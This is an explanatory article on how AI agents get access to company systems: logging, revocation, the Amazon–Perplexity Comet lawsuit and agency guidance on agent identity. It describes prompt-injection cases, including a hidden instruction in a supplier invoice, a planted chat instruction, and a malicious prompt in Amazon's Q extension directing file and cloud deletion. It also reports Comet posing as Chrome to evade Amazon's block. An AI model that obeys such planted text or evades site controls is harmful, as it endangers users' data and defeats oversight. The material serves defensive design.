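If Dana's assistant uses her signed-in browser after its own permission expires, the invoice system records its requests as hers, and an administrator might have to sign her out to stop them. How an assistant gets access therefore affects what an investigator can find out later and how easily the company can cut the assistant off.

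### Three records of one request

Suppose the assistant opens Harlow's invoice 2291 at 10:20 while working out what the company owes. Two months later, Harlow complains that someone has leaked its prices, and an investigator looks up who opened the invoice. Depending on the arrangement, the invoice system could have recorded the request in any of these ways:

```
Dana's name only
2026-12-01 10:20:14  user=dana  action=read  resource=invoice/2291

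The agent's name only
2026-12-01 10:20:14  user=office-assistant  action=read  resource=invoice/2291

Both names
2026-12-01 10:20:14  user=dana  agent=office-assistant
                     permission=invoices.read (grant 118)
                     action=read  resource=invoice/2291  task=T-4096
```

If the entry has only Dana's name, the investigator can't tell whether the invoice was read by Dana, her assistant or a thief with her session cookie. Dana might get the blame for something the assistant did. She could also have leaked the prices herself and blamed the assistant, and the investigator couldn't disprove it from the entry. The assistant's chat history might show a question about Harlow at 10:19, but that is weak evidence if Dana was also working in the invoice system that morning.

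If the entry has only the agent's name, Dana is no longer the obvious suspect, but the investigator can't tell who asked for the invoice, because the office assistant also works for Ruth and Tomas. For the overnight invoice checker, an entry like this is nearly complete, because nobody asks for each run and its sponsor is accountable for it.

The entry with both names shows that the assistant opened the invoice while working for Dana. It doesn't prove that she wanted that invoice opened, since the assistant could have been following a hidden instruction in something it had read. The investigator needs to see the rest of the task to find out.

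### What each field is for

| Field | In the example | What the investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | office-assistant | Which agent to examine or stop |
| User | dana | Whom the agent was working for |
| Permission used | invoices.read, grant 118 | Who approved the access, and whether it was too broad |
| Resource | invoice/2291 | What might have leaked |
| Action | read | Whether anything changed |
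| Time | 10:20:14 on 1 December | The order of events |
| Task identifier | T-4096 | Which other requests belonged to the same task |

The person who approved the access may not be the user. In Entra, for example, an administrator can approve an agent's delegated permissions for everyone, so the grant number might lead to that administrator, who may never have heard of Harlow.

The task identifier is most useful when every system records the same one. The software around the model should create it and attach it to each request, because a misled model might leave it out. Suppose the investigator searches for T-4096 and finds that the assistant read invoice 2291 at 10:20, then requested every other supplier's invoices and tried to send an email. The systems refused both requests. This would suggest that Harlow's own invoice contained a hidden instruction, and the investigator would have no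 reason to think that this task leaked Harlow's prices. This evidence exists only if the systems log refused requests, so each entry should also include the result.

Recording everything the model read would be even more informative, but it would put copies of invoices, and perhaps payroll, into a log that other people can open. The invoice number is usually enough to find the original.

These records can also be misleading if an assistant can get access in more than one way. If it switches to Dana's browser at 11:00, its later requests appear under her name, without an agent or task identifier. Someone who searches only for T-4096 could wrongly conclude that the assistant stopped when its permission expired.

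### Stopping one agent

The arrangement also determines who else loses access when an administrator stops an agent.

| How the agent gets access | How to stop this agent | What disabling Dana's account does |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's browser session | End the session, which signs Dana out too | Blocks new sign-ins, though an open session may continue |
| A personal token | Delete the token, which also breaks any script that uses it | Normally stops the agent, if the service checks her account on each request |
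| An OAuth connection | Remove the connection and wait for the current access token to expire | Normally prevents the agent from getting new tokens for her |
| Delegation that names both | Withdraw Dana's delegation, or disable the agent for everyone | Stops new work for Dana but not for her colleagues |
| A dedicated agent account | Disable the account | Usually nothing |

Access is most awkward to withdraw when the assistant uses Dana's browser session. Dana can close the assistant, which is enough if it is working properly and nobody has copied her cookie. If she suspects that someone has, she needs to end the session at the service. Some services list each session separately, but others only let her sign out everywhere, including on her phone.

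OAuth connections are easier to remove, but the effect may be delayed. Suppose the assistant has an access token that lasts from 10:00 to 11:00, and at 10:05 an administrator cancels the refresh token that renews it. Many services check only an access token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the login service whether it has been cancelled, so the assistant could keep reading invoices for another 55 minutes.

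Five-minute access tokens would reduce that delay to five minutes at most, as long as someone also cancels the refresh token. The assistant would have to renew its access token 12 times an hour, and its work would stop soon after any failure of the login service. The invoice system could instead check with the login service on every request, which would make cancellation almost immediate but slow each request slightly.

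A session can also stay open after the credential that opened it stops working. For example, a database may check a program's password only when the program connects. If an administrator later changes the password, the program can't reconnect with the old password, but it may still be able to use its existing connection. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end an agent's session.

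When withdrawing an agent's access, it is safer to first cancel whatever lets it renew that access, such as a refresh token, then end its open sessions and stop the software. If an administrator ends the session but leaves the refresh token in place, the software may sign in again a second later. Even after all these steps, the agent's memory may contain data it has already read, and an email it scheduled may still go out.

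### When the person who built the agent leaves

Suppose Ruth leaves the company and IT disables her account that evening. Her holiday-allowance agent reads the personnel files through her connection, so it soon stops working for everyone. Someone in a hurry might fix this by turning her account back on. The agent would then be using the access of a person who no longer works there, and its requests would appear in the log under her name.

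If the agent has its own account, it keeps working after Ruth leaves. That is convenient, but the agent may become orphaned, meaning it still has permissions but nobody is responsible for it. Entra's automatic transfer of sponsorship prevents this only if the new sponsor finds out what the agent does.

Ruth may also have copies of credentials that don't depend on her account. If she pasted a database key into the agent's settings, disabling her account doesn't change the key, and she could still use it if she can reach the database from outside. The company needs to know about such keys so that it can replace them when an employee leaves. Help Net Security reports that employees sometimes connect AI tools without approval from IT, and that some organisations rely on employees to disconnect them. Relying on employees to do this is a poor safeguard when they are about to leave.

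### How many companies say they have these controls

In a 2026 Delinea survey reported by Help Net Security, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Only 36% of IT respondents said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it.

Almost all the leaders (99.7%) said their organisations had a formal policy on what data AI tools could access. But only about 51% of organisations checked AI access against policy in real time, and fewer than one in five noticed the most recent case of an agent exceeding its intended scope while it was happening. Respondents often said detection took a day or longer, and an agent that keeps its access can do a lot in that time.

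The precision of the 42% figure depends on how many people Delinea surveyed and how it chose them, which Help Net Security doesn't report. A random sample of 100 people would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and a sample of 1,000 would give about three. Delinea sells products that authorize access at the moment of use and monitor sessions, so it benefits if companies believe they lack these controls.

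The wording of the questions makes the survey's percentages hard to interpret. An organisation without automatic removal may still withdraw access on a schedule, and the overnight invoice checker is supposed to keep its access between runs. "Always" is also a demanding standard, because an organisation that could trace 95% of cases would have to answer no. I therefore read the survey as evidence that these gaps are common, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact percentages.

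Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* reports another survey, which collected 228 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity controls for software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Aembit has much the same interest as Delinea, but the result is plausible because many assistants work through their users' accounts.

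### Whether an agent must identify itself to a website

Dana's company can change its own invoice system to record both names, but it can't change a shop's website, where the shop sees only what the customer's software sends. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over an assistant that uses customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself.

The assistant is part of Comet, Perplexity's web browser. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. According to a court brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group that supports Perplexity, the browser keeps the customer's login cookie on her own computer. The requests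 Amazon receives therefore look like the customer's own.

Browsers normally send a user-agent string, a short piece of text that identifies the program making the request. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) writes that Perplexity disguised its assistant, Comet, as Google Chrome. He says that when Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, Perplexity released a version that got around the block within 24 hours. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves. Kaba argues that shops need this to monitor agents and restrict those that put customers' data at risk, and he cites reports that prompt injection works on Comet. He also says Comet may miss the best price or the option to add an item to an existing delivery.

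An earlier Perplexity feature worked more like a dedicated account. According to Kaba, in 2024 Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed itself. Amazon objected to this too, because the practice broke Amazon's Prime terms and could make returns difficult.

Perplexity responds that its customers are the ones using Amazon. "The only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser," it said in a statement that SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Perplexity's appeal brief compared a Comet user to someone who visits Amazon with Apple's Safari browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that a win for Amazon would give websites a veto over the tools people use to read public pages and harm competition.

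The Safari comparison is convincing about whose computer contacts Amazon, but less so about identification, because Safari doesn't decide what to click and normally sends a user-agent string containing its own name. Perplexity would probably have lost access if Comet had identified itself, since Amazon had told the company before Comet's release that its AI products would not have permission to use the store. A user-agent string naming the assistant would make Amazon's logs more accurate, but it would also make the assistant easy to block. Blocking by user-agent string wouldn't do much against a malicious agent, because any program can send any string.

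### What the courts have decided

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from customers' password-protected accounts. She wrote that Perplexity had entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

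The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" as meaning a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the court found that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for using an AI browser.

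The ruling doesn't settle whether an agent must identify itself. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the result might differ if the assistant's maker contacted the website directly from its own servers. In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

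On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint that Amazon filed on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, which Amazon says doesn't identify itself either. A shop can evidently detect some agents that don't identify themselves. Amazon also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

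Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had trimmed the complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

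The appeals court's reasoning may also shift some of the risk to customers, because a customer who is considered the one accessing Amazon may also be the one breaking its terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this concern in comments published with McCarthy's article. He thinks it would be bad if people risked legal trouble by failing to check every website's terms, but he also asks why the law shouldn't support a shop that has clearly refused AI agents. Dana could face this risk if she asks her assistant to order printer paper through her Amazon account, since she agreed to the Conditions of Use when she opened the account.

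## Which arrangement suits which deployment

A company can decide whose permissions an assistant uses in the company's own systems, though it can't decide what a shop's website will accept from an assistant. The best choice of permissions depends on who asks for the work, whether they are signed in while the assistant does it, and who reads the result.

| Deployment | Whose permissions should set the limit | What the log should record | What fails if the choice is wrong |
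|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant, user present | Those that the user and the agent share | User and agent | With all of the user's access, it can approve a payment when she wanted a summary. With a broad account of its own, it can show her files she can't open. |
| Assistant shared by a department | Those that the person asking and the agent share | Person asking and agent | One employee gets answers through another's access. |
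| Scheduled job, nobody signed in | The agent's own | Agent, its sponsor and the run | With an employee's access, it can do things the job doesn't require, appears under her name and stops when she leaves. |
| Coding agent on a developer's machine | Those that the developer and the agent share, inside a closed-off environment | Developer and agent | A mistake or hidden instruction can destroy anything the developer could. |

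### When someone is signed in

Dana is at her desk when she uses her personal assistant, so the invoice system can check her permissions on every request. A token that names both Dana and the assistant suits this deployment best. If the invoice system doesn't support such tokens, an OAuth connection with a read-only scope is a reasonable second choice, because it still keeps the assistant from approving payments.

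A department's assistant needs the same check, applied to whoever is asking, and it also has to keep each user's stored credentials separate. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* describes a vault that stores tokens for outside services separately for each agent and each user. With such a vault, an assistant working for Tomas can't retrieve the token it obtained for Ruth.

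If everyone in the department has the same access, a separate agent account with those permissions would also work, but only until a trainee with less access joins.

### When nobody is signed in

According to AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, an agent acts autonomously when a schedule, an event, an alarm or another agent starts it with no user involved. The choice is easy for the overnight invoice checker, which should have its own account. But no user's permissions limit what the checker reads, so the company has to be careful about where the results go. If the checker saves its list of discrepancies in a folder open to the whole company, Tomas can read details that he isn't allowed to see in the invoice system.

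Dana might also want a summary of her own mail at six every morning, when nobody is signed in. The agent can use a refresh token limited to reading her mail, which normally stops working when the company disables her account. A dedicated account is a poor choice because an administrator would have to give it access to her mailbox and remember to remove that access when she leaves. The log should still name both Dana and the agent.

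Starting an agent in response to events needs more care than running it on a schedule, because an outsider can sometimes cause the event. If a supplier's email starts the agent, the supplier chooses when it runs and part of what it reads. That agent should only have permissions that would allow little harm if a stranger directed it.

When one agent starts another, the first may be working for a person. If a user named Dana asked for the work, the second agent should receive her identity and stay within her permissions, even though she isn't talking to it directly.

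### When the agent runs on a developer's machine

A coding agent runs commands on a machine where the developer may already be signed in to almost everything. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two of the institute's specialists warn that giving an agent the user's local account lets it both impersonate the user and act with broad access. They add that local agents are hard to register centrally.

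A July 2025 case in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, shows what this can expose. Someone planted a malicious prompt in Amazon's Q extension for a code editor. The extension launched an agent with confirmations turned off and with instructions to delete the user's files, find AWS credentials on the machine and use them to delete cloud resources. A syntax error kept the attack from working, so no customer lost anything.

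A separate account wouldn't have been enough if the agent could still reach the developer's own credentials. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, to limit what they can interact with. The developer could put a token for one repository in the container and leave the production credentials outside.

AWS also recommends a company-wide rule that stops anything tagged as an agent from taking on a role meant for a human operator. This is a useful extra safeguard for agents with their own roles, but it can't stop a coding agent that is already using the developer's session, because AWS can't tell the agent's requests from the developer's.

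### An answer that several people will read

Suppose Dana, Ruth and Tomas share a group chat with the office assistant. All three can read the staff handbook, but only Ruth can read payroll. She asks in the chat what overtime cost in March, and everyone will see whatever the assistant posts.

If the assistant uses the asker's permissions, both Ruth and Tomas see the answer to her question. Ruth is allowed to see the figure and could have typed it into the chat herself, but then she would have known what she was sharing. The assistant chooses its own sources and might add a breakdown by driver. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which checks only the asker's permissions, warns the asker about this risk. A warning is more useful if she can see the answer before everyone else does.

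Using the asker's permissions also lets other members influence what the assistant does with that access. If the assistant reads the conversation for context, Tomas could post "always list overtime by name" on Monday and wait for it to follow that instruction when Ruth asks her question on Tuesday.

The alternative is to use only what every member can read:

posted answer = agent's permissions ∩ Dana's ∩ Ruth's ∩ Tomas's

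Limiting the assistant to files that every group member can open keeps the payroll out of the chat, but it leaves the assistant with little except the handbook. The set of shared files tends to shrink as the group grows. If each of 20 members could open 95% of the company's files, and their access were independent, all 20 could open only about 36% of them. Real colleagues' access overlaps more, but one temporary worker with limited access can still make the assistant much less useful to everyone else, who may not understand why it stopped answering.

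The shared rule is also harder to build. A delegation token normally names one user, so the assistant can't use Ruth's token to check what Tomas may open in the payroll system. It needs either an index that stores each file's access list or permission to look up other people's access. A simpler approximation is to let the assistant use only files that someone has already shared with the whole chat.

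Neither rule stops people who join a chat later from reading earlier answers. If the company adds a contractor to the chat on Friday and new members can see its history, the contractor can read what the assistant posted on Monday.

A sensible compromise is to use the shared permissions for anything the assistant posts and Ruth's own permissions for a private reply to her. She can then decide whether to post the overtime figure. Dana might have to wait for an answer she is allowed to see, but that is less harmful than accidentally showing Tomas the payroll.

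Checking access to every file still won't prevent every improper disclosure. All three might be allowed to read the drivers' timesheets and the company's pay scales, which together reveal what each driver earned. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to determine how sensitive data becomes when an agent combines it, and whether users are authorized to see the combined response. Permission intersection doesn't answer this, because it checks access to the sources and not what someone can work out from them.

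### Why the official guidance seems to conflict

AWS says that an agent should never inherit the permissions of a human identity. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, recommends "delegated access from the user account" for an agent that represents one user. A company could reasonably conclude that it can't follow both.

In July 2026, Microsoft advised companies to treat every agent as a "first-class principal", with a dedicated identity, a named owner and a documented purpose. It also recommended that each agent's roles match small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, and that any additional permission expire.

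OWASP, a security non-profit, puts "Identity and Privilege Abuse" third in its 2026 list of risks for AI agents. According to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI03 Explained*, the entry covers agents that lack a distinct, governed identity, including tools that inherit too much access from the machine they run on and agents that share one identity across users. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* recommends limiting credentials by task and time, and authorizing each action. PointGuard AI sells such controls, but its advice agrees with Microsoft's.

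| Guidance | Which agents it covers | Identity | Limit on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | All | The agent's own, with the user named in the token when there is one | The agent's minimum, and also the user's permissions when it acts for someone |
| Microsoft | All | The agent's own, with a named owner | Roles for small tasks, with temporary additions |
| MITRE, single-user entry | Agents that represent one user | One that the company manages and later retires | Delegated by the user, and never more than the user could have |
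| MITRE, privileged entry | Agents with elevated access or several users | Not specified | The agent's own roles, limited to its tasks |
| OWASP, as Zealynx and PointGuard AI describe it | All | Distinct for each agent | Limited by task and time |

Most of the conflict disappears when identity and permissions are treated as separate questions. AWS recommends giving the agent its own identity and minimal permissions, but also says that a user's permissions must limit whatever the agent does for that user. The agent therefore can't exceed the user's access, but it doesn't automatically receive all of it. MITRE sets the same limit when it says that a representative agent shouldn't have permissions its user wouldn't be granted. Microsoft's advice is also compatible with delegation, since it asks companies to log the user an agent acts for.

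An assistant would satisfy all of this guidance if it could use only the permissions that both Dana and the agent have, and if the log recorded both names. MITRE's privileged entry is a better match for the invoice checker, because the checker doesn't act on anyone's behalf.

MITRE and AWS differ somewhat on how to delegate. MITRE's entry doesn't rule out impersonation, so a company could let the agent take on Dana's role and still follow the entry. AWS lists that as a common mistake because it lets the agent do everything Dana can do for the whole session and makes the records ambiguous.

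The guidance also differs on whether inheriting the user's permissions is a protection or a danger. PromptRiskDB's *Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration*, a copy of MITRE's entry with notes on particular attacks, explains that inherited permissions can limit what an attacker reaches through a compromised agent. OWASP's entry treats excessive inheritance as part of the problem. Both are right, because they compare inheritance with different alternatives. Dana's access is much narrower than an administrator's, but much wider than a question about Harlow's invoices requires.

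Two systems can record both the user and the assistant in incompatible ways. In the standard token exchange, the subject claim names Dana and the actor claim names the assistant. AWS describes a custom alternative in which the subject claim names the agent and an "onBehalfOf" claim names the user. A service that checks only the subject would apply Dana's permissions to the first token. It would apply the agent's permissions to the second, which could let Tomas read payroll through the office assistant again.

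Two US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance in spring 2026, according to Token Security's *CISA Releases Guidance to Help Organizations Secure Agentic AI* (2026). Enterprise Security Tech reports that the guidance similarly recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with tightly scoped privileges.

### What NIST asked and what it has published since

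NIST hasn't yet produced detailed instructions. Its February 2026 concept paper was a request for help planning a project. Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last or exist only for one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. They also asked how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to handle work on someone's behalf, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorization. Another question was how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, which is the difficulty behind most task-scoping systems.

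The proposed project covers agents inside organisations and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. It also excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents and adds them to a model's input. An assistant that only searches files and answers questions might therefore fall outside the project, even though it can expose payroll data in a group chat.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk. That suggests strong interest but doesn't make the responses a representative sample. At least one, SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), came from a company that builds identity software.

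In an August blog post that drew on the comments, NIST told organisations not to share users' credentials with agents and to give agents unique identifiers bound to the user or system operating them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for agent identity.

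Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Each agent should have an accountable identity that is distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved in higher-stakes actions. A company should also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and keep a record that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

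The project is meant to produce a practice guide with working examples from NIST's laboratory. According to a November copy of its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has released a summary of the comments and is still taking feedback. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) Companies choosing an arrangement in December 2026 can therefore use NIST's principles, but its tested designs aren't available yet.

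### Whether an agent deserves less trust than its user

Michael Scott, head of information security at the data-access company Immuta, argues that agents should be "lower-trust identities". In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he says an agent shouldn't automatically receive all of an employee's access, because it might find routes to a goal that a person wouldn't try or notice connections that a person would miss.

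Scott's judgement is based on experience rather than measurement, and his company benefits if customers agree, but the evidence on prompt injection and on agents choosing overly powerful tools supports him. His argument doesn't depend on agents doing worse work than people. An agent might compare invoices more accurately than Dana and still be easier for a stranger to manipulate with a hidden instruction.

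However, trusting an agent less doesn't always mean giving it less access. MITRE recognises that some agents need higher privileges than a normal user, and the agent that looks up Tomas's remaining holiday may be one of them. To avoid relying on the agent's judgement, the company can give it access only to the leave records and use ordinary software to ensure that it returns only Tomas's.

Scott suggests asking vendors to demonstrate what happens when an authorized agent requests data that its task doesn't need. Some products block the access, while others only report it afterwards.

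### Who keeps the permissions up to date

The practical objection to separate permissions is that someone has to create and maintain them, while the user's permissions already exist. For each agent, Microsoft recommends onboarding checks, credential rotation, regular access reviews, new approval when the agent's work changes materially, and practice at shutting the agent down. If a company has 20 agents and spends an hour reviewing each one every three months, the reviews alone take 80 hours a year.

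Companies under pressure tend to skip the work of limiting an agent's permissions. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it's quick. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it adds more write access than intended and moves on. An agent with its own poorly managed permissions may be more dangerous than one that inherits the permissions of a junior employee.

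The objection is strongest for a personal assistant that only reads, because the company would gain little by copying every file's access list for the agent, and the copy would soon be wrong. But permission intersection doesn't require a copy. The agent's own permissions can be a list short enough to review in a few minutes, such as "read invoices, never approve payments", while the invoice system uses Dana's permissions to decide which invoices the agent can read.

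A scheduled job has no user whose permissions can limit its access, so its own permissions have to be precise. It deserves more review time than a personal assistant does. AWS warns against reviewing agents only once a year, as companies often do for employees, because new tools and prompts can change what an agent does much faster.

AWS also warns against adding a permission whenever an agent gets an access-denied error. If the invoice checker fails because it tried to open the payroll, its owner should find out why it tried before granting access, since the agent might have followed an instruction hidden in an invoice.
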